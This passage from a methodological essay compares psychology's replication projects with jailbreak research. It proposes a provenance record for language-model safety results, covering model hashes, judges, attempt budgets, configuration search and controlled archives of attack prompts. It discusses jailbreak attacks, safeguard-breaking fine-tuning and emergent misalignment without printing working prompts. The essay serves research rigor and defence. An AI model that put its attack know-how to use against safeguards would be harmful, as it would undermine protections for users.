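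*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur, Baranski and colleagues, 2020) later tested the complaint about poor plans directly. It took ten of the replications whose design had worried the original researchers, had experts revise the plans, and ran both the old and new versions. The median correlation was 0.04 with the old plans and 0.05 with the revised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. The design of the replication was evidently not the main problem for these ten findings, though they are too few to settle the whole dispute.

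### The same experiments at many sites

A finding may fail to replicate simply because the new participants differ from the original ones. To see how often this happens, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 experiments with 125 groups of people in 36 countries and territories. Each group did about half of the experiments. The median number of participants per finding was 7,157, compared with 112 in the original studies, according to the Center for Open Science's 2018 announcement of the results.

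Fifteen of the 28 findings (54%) replicated at the usual threshold for significance. Those that failed tended to fail across the samples. A reported link between moral violations and a desire for cleansing, for example, showed no overall effect and was not significant in 94% of the samples. By contrast, one version of the trolley dilemma, about whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several, gave a significant result in every sample.

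Klein and colleagues then asked where the variation in effect sizes came from. In simplified form, they modelled the effect size $y_{es}$ of experiment $e$ in sample $s$ as

$$y_{es} = \mu + a_e + b_s + \varepsilon_{es},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_e$ is specific to the experiment, $b_s$ is specific to the sample, and $\varepsilon_{es}$ is everything else. The experiment accounted for 78.2% of the variation and the sample for 0.4%. A psychologist who wants to predict an effect size therefore gains almost nothing from knowing which group of people took part.

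The 0.4% covers only samples that have larger or smaller effects across all experiments. A sample could also respond unusually to one experiment, and that variation is in the last term, mixed with sampling error. Klein and colleagues checked for it separately and found almost none in 19 of the 28 experiments and a little in eight. The clear exception was a study of whether people associate north with wealth, an association that plausibly depends on where wealthy people live locally.

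The low variation partly reflects the failed replications, because an effect that doesn't exist can't vary much. Eight of the 11 experiments with statistically significant variation between samples were among the ten with the largest effects.

All the sites also followed the same instructions. Stanley and Doucouliagos (2019), in *What differences in heterogeneity can tell us about research*, instead compared the original effects with the new ones. After removing sampling error, they found that the two typically differed by about 0.49 standard deviations, which is larger than the typical effect in psychology. They attribute the gap to selective publication, questionable research practices and unnoticed differences in method. Agreement between sites that share a protocol is therefore weak evidence that laboratories would agree if each designed its own.

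### Why checkpoints are not like sites

Running one attack on many checkpoints is much like running one psychology study at many sites, but the results look very different. In the Jailbreak Foundry comparison of ten models, the average attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 9.1% to 78.8%, although the attacks and the judge were the same for every model, so predicting an ASR requires knowing the model.

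Part of this contrast comes from what the two fields measure. A psychology effect is usually a difference between two conditions at the same site, so a site where everybody scores high doesn't stand out. An ASR is the rate under attack alone, so a fairer comparison would subtract each model's rate of harmful answers without the attack. Even then, the popular internet prompt in JailbreakRadar raised the rate by about 47 percentage points on Vicuna and lowered it by 39 on Llama 3. Few of the effects in Many Labs 2 changed direction between samples like this.

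The comparison breaks down for other reasons too:

- A site in Many Labs 2 averaged over roughly 120 people, whereas a checkpoint is a single system. Testing it on 100 requests is more like asking one person 100 questions, and individual people differ far more than group averages do.
- Checkpoints can be close relatives. Ten models fine-tuned from the same base share most of their weak points, so they provide much less evidence than ten independent sites.
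- Developers read jailbreak papers and train against the attacks. Publishing a psychology study doesn't retrain the population.

A failure to replicate a jailbreak result on a new checkpoint is weak evidence against the original result, while a failure at 60 sites is strong evidence against a psychology finding that was supposed to apply to people in general. Psychologists argued for years about whether a change in participants had spoiled a replication, but jailbreak researchers can check whether a change in model did so by retesting the original model, if its weights are downloadable.

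### The newest results

The largest recent effort is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Its replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), retested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals in psychology, economics, education and other fields.

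| Project | Retested | Significant in the original direction | Typical effect, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 97 findings | 36% | Correlation of 0.40, then 0.20 |
| Klein and colleagues | 28 findings | 54% | Difference of 0.60 standard deviations, then 0.15 |
| Tyner and colleagues | 164 papers | 49% | Correlation of 0.25, then 0.10 |

The replication rate for psychology alone was also 49%. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, so small samples can't explain the failures. In about 10% of the papers, the new result was significant in the opposite direction. The overall rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 criteria for success.

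Teams could choose which papers to attempt, a common weakness in such samples. From 1,500 eligible papers, they started work on 198 and finished 164. They may have favored easier studies, which might replicate more or less often than difficult ones.

### How ordinary choices inflate results

*Selective reporting* means publishing positive results and leaving out the rest. Tyner and colleagues sampled 200 papers and estimated that 89.6% of their claims were statistically significant. That is far above the rate at which such claims replicate, and it is hard to explain unless researchers or journals filtered out many negative results.

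*Flexible analysis* can produce a positive result even from a single dataset. A psychologist might measure several outcomes, exclude unusual participants, or keep recruiting until the result becomes significant. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn) used simulations and two real experiments to show how easily such choices produce evidence for a false claim. If a treatment does nothing and a study measures five independent outcomes, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%.

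Small samples make the exaggeration worse. Suppose a treatment raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and a study compares two groups of 56 people. The result is significant only if the measured difference is at least 0.37 standard deviations. So every significant result in the right direction will be at least 1.85 times the true effect, even if everyone analyses the data honestly.

The same thing happens when jailbreak researchers try several configurations of an attack and report the best. Suppose that every configuration has a true ASR of 50%. On 50 requests, the standard error is 7.1 points, so some will look better than others by luck. With $m$ configurations, $n$ requests and a true rate $p$, the highest measured rate will on average be about

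$$p + c_m\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $c_m$ is the average maximum of $m$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten configurations, $c_m$ is 1.54, and the best one will appear to succeed on about 61% of requests.

| Configurations tried | Average best ASR, 50 requests | Average best ASR, 500 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 58.2% | 52.6% |
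| 10 | 60.9% | 53.4% |
| 20 | 63.2% | 54.2% |

An equally strong older attack, tested once with its default settings, would average 50%. The paper would then report an 11-point improvement that doesn't exist. The formula assumes that the configurations' errors are independent. If all the configurations are tested on the same 50 requests and their measured rates have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation drops to about 8 points.

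This bias is easy to remove by choosing the configuration on one set of requests and reporting its ASR on another. Maple and colleagues did this for the MLCommons benchmark by choosing the attack settings on spare requests.

Published attack success rates don't seem to shrink on retesting the way psychology effects do. The rebuilt attacks in Jailbreak Foundry came close to their published rates on average, even without the extra repairs. But a new attack's lead over older ones is the closer equivalent of a psychology effect, and unequal tuning matters most there. Fang and colleagues didn't rerun those comparisons.

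### Deciding before seeing the results

*Pre-registration* means publishing the hypothesis, sample size and analysis plan before collecting data. Readers can then see whether the researchers changed the plan. In a *registered report*, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results, which removes the incentive to hide negative ones. Many Labs 2 was a registered report.

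The replication projects provide indirect evidence that these measures matter. Their teams planned the analysis in advance and reported failures as well as successes, and they got far fewer positive results than ordinary papers do, even though they were testing findings already reported as positive, which should have made success more likely. But this doesn't show that pre-registering an original study makes its finding more likely to replicate. A vague plan can leave researchers nearly as much freedom as no plan, and expert review before data collection did little to improve replication of the ten findings in *Many Labs 5*.

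In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), another part of SCORE, at least five people independently reanalysed the original data for each of 100 claims, one per study. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave an effect size within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, but 74% reached the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite.

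Several teams could score the same set of stored jailbreak responses without querying the model again. Comparing their scores would show how much the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the scoring. It would not show which team is right, since teams that all used the same faulty judge would agree on the wrong scores.

Critics often say that advance plans fit exploratory work badly. Red teamers, for example, don't know which prompt will work until they find it, and they revise their approach after every answer. If a journal takes months to review a plan, the provider could also retire the model before testing begins. Tyner and colleagues acknowledge that research aimed at discovery will produce many false leads and occasional big rewards, and that nobody knows the ideal replication rate.

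The criticism applies to searching for an attack, but not to measuring how often it works. A researcher who finds a prompt that draws out dangerous instructions can show that the weakness exists by saving the response, without planning the test in advance. To claim that the attack works on 60% of requests, the researcher can fix the attack, checkpoint, judge and attempt budget, record them with the date, and then run the test once on new requests. This adds perhaps a day to the project and keeps the exploratory figure separate from the confirmatory one. That distinction mattered for emergent misalignment, where questions chosen afterwards gave a much higher rate than the pre-registered ones.

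## A provenance standard for safety papers

Most published AI test results leave out information needed to rerun them. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 public results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported results, the outside group had reported 16.6% of the basic settings and the developer 0.0%.

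Much of this data comes from the repository that Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Every Eval Ever*. They found 31 reporting formats, which give the temperature in only 23% of records on average. Some missing details may be in a paper's appendix but not in the repository, so actual reporting is probably somewhat better than these figures suggest. The omissions still matter because published scores for one early Llama model on the same exam were 63.7 and 48.8, a gap that came from the harness.

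A *provenance record* is a published account of exactly which models, code, data and settings produced a result. No existing standard covers everything a record for a jailbreak or fine-tuning result should include, so the nine fields below are a proposal, as are the levels and minimum numbers after them.

### Nine fields

| Field | What to publish | A failure it would have exposed |
|---|---|---|
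| Model | If downloadable: hash of the weights, repository revision, parent checkpoint. If hosted: provider, snapshot, dates of first and last query | MLCommons tested a model that had helped write its attack prompts |
| Input | Tokenizer, chat template, system prompt, exact tokens sent | Older tools counted GCG prompts that no user could type |
| Serving | Precision of weights and cache, software, hardware, known filters | A 4-bit Llama complied with 10 points fewer jailbreak prompts than the original |
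| Fine-tuning | Data, recipe, every training seed, rule for choosing the checkpoint | Two safeguards that looked durable failed under new seeds |
| Sampling | Decoding settings, length limit, reasoning setting, sampling seeds, attempt budget | A new attack got 392 responses per request and its rival got one |
| Judge | Version, rubric, settings, error rates on these responses | Keyword matching gave 96% to an attack that a stricter judge put at 3% |
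| Requests | Full list, source, every exclusion | A misalignment rate of 20% came from eight questions picked afterwards |
| Responses | Every response with its label, including failed calls | Empty answers counted as wrong answers |
| Search | Every configuration tried, its score, the requests used | The best of ten equally good configurations looks 11 points too strong |

A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit number from a file of any size, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different number. Two laboratories can therefore confirm that they have identical weights by comparing 64 characters. They can check the surrounding files, such as the chat template, by comparing repository revisions. This matters because a developer can replace the template without renaming the model.

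Compressing the weights, or just saving them in another format, changes the hash, so the record also needs to name the parent checkpoint. Naming it would have exposed the Qwen overlap in the MLCommons benchmark.

Testers outside the provider can't hash a hosted model, but they can follow the example of *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026). It lists each closed model's identifier and access date, and estimates how much scores vary when the same test is rerun with fixed settings.

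The tokens a model received are better evidence of its input than a description of how the software assembled them. *AdversariaLLM* stores every token that reaches the model, including the system prompt and the template's markers. Its check found only 2% more impossible token sequences than existing tools did, but those extra sequences appeared in 94% of 3,000 GCG runs.

The entries for requests and responses are useful even when a paper uses a well-known benchmark, because they can reveal problems that an average score does not show. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a widely used harness, and compared the models' answers with the official ones. On one benchmark, the rerun used different test examples despite following the same recipe, because a data-processing library had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official answers from the Pythia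 model were empty and had scored zero, whereas the rerun produced real answers with low scores.

For the search field, the best existing advice is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK, the EU and Japan. It tells evaluators to record the settings they discarded and to keep the final test items separate from those used for tuning. It suggests starting with 70–80% of items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, though it says the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. That split would suit jailbreak work badly. With 100 requests, it would leave about 25 for measuring the published rate, with a margin of error of around 20 points either way. A jailbreak paper should usually reverse the split.

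### Interpret, rerun, audit

A paper does not have to include all nine fields in full. How much detail it needs depends on how readers will use the result.

To *interpret* a result, a reader needs about a page of information: the model and test dates, precision, whether there was a system prompt, the decoding settings and attempt budget, the judge and its error rates, the number and source of the requests, the number of configurations tried, and the rate without any attack. This is enough to tell whether two papers measured the same thing. Every safety paper should include this page, and there is rarely a safety reason to withhold it because it contains no prompts.

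To *rerun* a result, another laboratory also needs the hashes, code, requests, template, training data and seeds. Any claim that one attack, defence or recipe beats another should meet this level, because such claims often depend on how well the researchers tuned the losing method.

To *audit* a result, an outsider needs the raw responses, all the labels, the logs of failed calls and the scores of abandoned configurations. With these, the auditor can recompute the published number without querying the model. Someone independent should audit a number before a developer or regulator relies on it to decide whether to release a model.

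These levels don't always build on one another. After a provider withdraws a snapshot, nobody can rerun the test, but an auditor can still check the stored responses.

### How much testing each claim needs

These minimums are proposals. They assume that each checkpoint gets the full attempt budget on every request.

| Claim | Checkpoints | Training seeds | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model can give a particular harmful answer | 1 | None | 1 saved response that an expert has checked |
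| An attack works on a stated share of requests | 1 | None | 200 not used for tuning |
| One attack beats another on a given model | 1 | None | The same 200 for both, with equal budgets and tuning |
| An attack works on most current models | 5 to 10 with separate pretraining | None | 100 per model |
| A fine-tuning recipe changes safety | 2 unrelated base models | 5 per recipe and base model | 200 per trained checkpoint |
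| A safeguard resists a fine-tuning attack | Each released version | 20 for the strongest attack | 200 per trained checkpoint |

With 200 requests, the margin of error for a single rate is at most 7 points either way. A close comparison needs more.

The number of models follows from a simple calculation. Suppose an attack works on a share $q$ of current models, where the team has defined "works" in advance, for instance as a success rate above 20%. The chance that it works on all $V$ models in a random sample is

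$$q^V.$$

If an attack worked on only half of all models, it would still succeed on all four models in a sample of four 6% of the time, and on all five in a sample of five 3% of the time. Five models is therefore the smallest sample that can support the word "most" at the usual 5% threshold, and the attack must succeed on all of them. In a sample of ten, nine successes are enough but eight are not. These numbers are minimums because researchers don't choose models at random. Models fine-tuned from the same parent should count as one.

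Safeguard tests need more seeds because a single failure matters. If a fine-tuning attack breaks a safeguard on 45% of training seeds, five runs will miss the problem about 5% of the time. With 20 runs, the chance of missing the problem is about the same for an attack that works on only 14% of seeds. Adding seeds does not test the safeguard against attacks the team did not try.

For each attack, people should read and label the responses to at least 40 requests that the judge counted as successes and 40 that it counted as failures, all chosen at random.

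### A worked record

In this invented example, a team tests an attack called Lantern on a downloadable model called Harbor-8B and reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 42% within ten attempts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Harbor-8B-Instruct, revision 4e1c…, weights SHA-256 9b7f…, parent Harbor-8B-Base |
| Input | Tokenizer and template from the same revision, no system prompt, template date fixed at September 1, 2026, tokens stored |
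| Serving | 16-bit weights and cache, named software version, one type of processor, no filter |
| Fine-tuning | None by the testers |
| Sampling | Temperature 1, top_p 1, up to 1,024 tokens, seeds 1–10, all ten responses drawn for every request |
| Judge | Open model with its own hash, published rubric, temperature 0. People confirmed 34 of 40 successes and found harm in 2 of 40 failures |
| Requests | 200 drawn at random from 300, no exclusions |
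| Responses | 2,000 with the attack and 2,000 without, 11 failed calls repeated |
| Search | 12 configurations on the other 100 requests, best ASR 50% |
| Result | 84 of 200 requests (42%) with the attack, 28 of 200 (14%) without |

A reader would probably look first at the success rate without the attack. Asking plainly ten times already works on 14% of requests, so Lantern's 42% success rate is a gain of 28 points.

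The human checks then allow a correction. Let $p$ be the observed ASR, $v$ the share of the judge's successes that people confirm, and $m$ the share of its failures in which people find harm. The estimated true rate is

$$\theta = pv + (1-p)m.$$

Here $v = 34/40 = 0.85$ and $m = 2/40 = 0.05$, so $\theta = 0.42 \times 0.85 + 0.58 \times 0.05$, or about 39%. Both rates come from checks of responses in this test, so the correction doesn't rely on error rates measured on other models or attacks. The margin of error, including the uncertainty in the checks, is about 8 points. But the team did not check the responses without the attack, so the 28-point gain depends on the judge being about as accurate on those.

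The search field also explains why Lantern scored 50% on the tuning requests but 42% on new ones. If all twelve configurations were equally good, luck alone would raise the best score on 100 requests by about 8 points, so the drop isn't suspicious.

Suppose a second laboratory tests Harbor-8B through a hosting company and gets 26%. With 200 requests in each test, a 16-point gap is too large to attribute to chance. The laboratory can start with the least expensive check, which is to run its own judge on the first team's stored responses without querying Harbor-8B. If the judge returns about 42%, the laboratory can download the weights, check the hash and send the stored tokens. If that also gives about 42%, the difference comes from the hosting company or the laboratory's own prompts. The laboratory can then compare its setup with the precision, template date, length limit and filters listed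 in the record.

The stored responses also keep a successful replication from being mistaken for a failed one. Suppose the judge flagged 180 of the 2,000 responses to Lantern, a single-attempt ASR of 9%. A laboratory that draws one response per request and gets 10% has confirmed the result, even though its figure is about a quarter of the paper's headline ASR.

### Existing tools and rules

The 2024 JailbreakBench archive already covers much of this for jailbreaks, and stores the attack settings with each prompt and response. Chao and colleagues tested their judge against expert labels on 300 examples, and it wrongly flagged 11.6% of harmless cases and missed 5.5% of harmful ones. The harness limits answers to 150 tokens by default, so its results may not match those from a harness that allows longer answers.

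The archive is weakest at documenting the search for an attack. Its most effective attack averaged two queries per request on Vicuna, but that figure excludes the queries used to develop the attack's prompt template and starting point. Comparing two queries with GCG's 256,000 is therefore misleading about the total effort.

*AdversariaLLM* has the most complete record of inputs, and its companion package warns users when a judge's settings differ from those in the original paper. It mainly supports downloadable models so far. Fang and colleagues describe how Jailbreak Foundry also saves the configuration, cost and individual results of each run.

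Every Eval Ever is the best candidate for a common file format. It can convert logs from HELM, Inspect AI and lm-eval-harness, three popular evaluation tools, and it checks new records automatically. When two groups report different scores for the same model, it keeps both. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results. But it accepts incomplete records by design, so using the format does not guarantee that the important fields are filled in. A safety version would need compulsory fields for the attempt budget, judge error and search.

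*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting template for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Its items include the model versions, the version of any automated grader, the number of full runs and a confidence interval. Most of it would transfer easily to refusal tests.

Researchers fill in conference checklists about what they have disclosed, and there is little evidence that these checklists have improved disclosure. The ACM's badge for reproduced results is stronger because another team must obtain the results too, but it can't show that a hosted model will behave the same way next year.

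In *model signing*, the developer signs a hash of the model file with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file comes from that developer and has not changed since it was signed. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for this in 2025. A signature would help a laboratory that downloads weights from a third party, but it does not record how the laboratory then used them.

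Official guidance is still mostly in draft or aimed at other kinds of tests. The international network's July 2026 document comes closest to the proposed record. It recommends keeping the model version, provider, code revision, all settings, and full logs from both the model and the judge. But it explicitly excludes red teaming, including automated refusal tests, so it does not formally apply to jailbreak papers.

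NIST, the US standards agency, published the first draft of its guide to benchmark testing in January 2026 and took comments until March 31, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The network's guidance still cited that draft in July. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, covers statistical models for measuring uncertainty and uses 22 language models as examples. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) summarises a draft method that NIST published in August for organisations that want to design their own evaluations.

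Two newer drafts are closer to safety research. One sets out a taxonomy of attacks and defences, and NIST (2026) announced in November that it is open for comment until December 18. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduces the other, which covers how much AI helps people carry out tasks and is open for comment until February 22. (NIST now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in these titles.) A shared taxonomy would help papers name their attacks consistently, but they would still need to record the settings.

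Maple and colleagues report that MLCommons has contributed advice on responsible disclosure to ISO/IEC 42119-8, part of an international series of standards on testing AI. MLCommons plans further contributions, so the rules on what to disclose may well change.

### Open archives and controlled access

Publishing every prompt makes a result easy to check, but it also gives attackers working prompts and gives developers the answers to the test.

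Chao and colleagues released JailbreakBench's archive of jailbreak prompts publicly. They argued that most attack code was already public, that search engines could supply most of the harmful information, and that developers could train models on the archived prompts to make them safer. They shared the material with leading AI companies before releasing it. Public release also protects jailbreaks from being lost, since some websites that collected them have gone offline. Within two months, other researchers, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team, were using the archive's prompts, requests and judge instructions.

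The argument about public code doesn't apply to a new attack, and the argument about search engines gets weaker as models become able to explain things their users could not have found or understood alone. Training a model on the prompts helps it refuse them, but it also spoils them as a test.

MLCommons took nearly the opposite approach. It publishes overall grades, the grading rubric and the judge's measured error rates, but withholds the names of the attacks, the final prompts, the code and the models that make up the judge. Authorised auditors and researchers can see the evidence under controlled conditions. Maple and colleagues treated every disclosure as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one. Their criteria included severity, whether the content has any lawful use, and whether a lack of information holds attackers back.

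This led to different publication plans for different harms. For weapons of mass harm, Maple and colleagues expect never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models. For child sexual exploitation, specialists told them that results for each model would help the organisations that respond to such abuse, so they expect to release those once they can give margins of error. That condition is sensible because calling a model unsafe on this subject is a serious accusation, and the judge often flags safe replies.

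Because of the secrecy, outsiders can't check whether MLCommons implemented the attacks correctly, including those whose published success rates it failed to reproduce. The only outside check that Maple and colleagues mention is a review of the attack code by a member organisation, which is useful but not fully independent.

Neither policy suits every paper. A reasonable default would be to always publish the information needed to interpret the results, and to publish the prompts too when the attack is already public and the responses add little danger. New attacks that work on current models should be kept under controlled access, with a date for reconsidering the decision. The requests used for testing could stay private, with a similar set published for tuning. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a related idea, a new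 NIST programme that tests models on data their developers can't see. The programme's first tests involve image analysis, not jailbreaks.

### Sealing evidence without publishing it

A team can commit to a secret file by publishing its hash. Let $x$ be the file, $r$ a long random number and $H$ the hash function. The team publishes

$$c = H(r \,\|\, x),$$

where $\|$ means joining the two together, and keeps $r$ and $x$ private. If a dispute arises, it gives both to a reviewer, who recomputes $c$. A match shows that the file has not changed since the team published the hash. The random number stops outsiders from guessing. Without it, anyone could hash a list of well-known jailbreak prompts and see whether one matched.

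The same idea works for single responses. The team commits to each response separately, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one hash remains. To prove later that a particular response was among 2,000, the team needs to reveal only that response, its random number and about 11 other hashes, so the other responses stay secret.

Commitments don't help if the team loses its files or refuses to open them. To guard against this, the team can place an encrypted copy in *escrow* with a third party, such as a university archive, under written rules for release. The rules might, for example, let a journal open the copy if the authors stop replying or another laboratory reports a conflicting result.

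Trustworthy reviewers still have to examine the evidence. They should have no stake in the result, enough access to rerun the scoring, and the right to publish their conclusion even if the authors object. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI companies that have promised outside evaluators access, along with the question of how to make the results useful.

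### What a hash cannot prove

A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but not that the file produced the published responses, since someone could hash one model and test another. It also does not show that the training data matched the paper's description or that the judge's verdicts were correct.

A team could also still report selectively by running 20 tests, committing to each one and later revealing only the best. A public registry could prevent this by numbering each team's commitments and requiring the team to account for all of them. The registry would still miss any tests run before the first entry, so the search field depends partly on the team's honesty.

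Provenance is hardest to establish for hosted models. Testers can record the snapshot, dates, region, account type and any fingerprint in the responses, and they can keep sending a few monitoring prompts to detect later changes. Providers could do much more by attaching a signed receipt to each response, containing the time, hashes of the prompt and response, and a commitment to the full configuration that produced it. If the provider reused the same commitment until the configuration changed, readers could detect changes without learning trade secrets. They would still have to trust the provider to report its configuration truthfully, but a false receipt would be evidence against the provider if the truth came out.

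Testing a hosted model also reveals the test to its provider. MLCommons left closed models out of its first full release partly to keep control of its prompts. A team with private prompts can ask the provider to agree not to store or train on them, but it can't easily verify that the provider complies.

### Cost

Full records take up little space. The 4,000 responses in the Lantern example would take up about 16 megabytes. Chao and colleagues report that GCG uses 17 million tokens per request. Even at that rate, all the tokens from a test on 100 requests would fit in about 7 gigabytes, less than half the size of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits.

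Filling in forms is a bigger obstacle. Reuel and colleagues note that researchers have never widely adopted documentation they must complete by hand. The harness should therefore write the record as it runs, leaving people to add only what it can't log, such as why they excluded a request.

Human labels and repeated training cost the most. Checking 80 requests with ten responses each means reading 800 responses, which takes about 13 hours at a minute per response. Comparing two fine-tuning recipes on two base models with five seeds takes 20 training runs. The international network doesn't specify which steps an evaluator with little money should take first. A small team could start with the page needed for interpretation and the raw responses, which cost almost nothing, and then check the judge. If it can afford only one training run, it can still publish a useful result, as long as it limits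 its claim to that checkpoint and doesn't extend it to the recipe.
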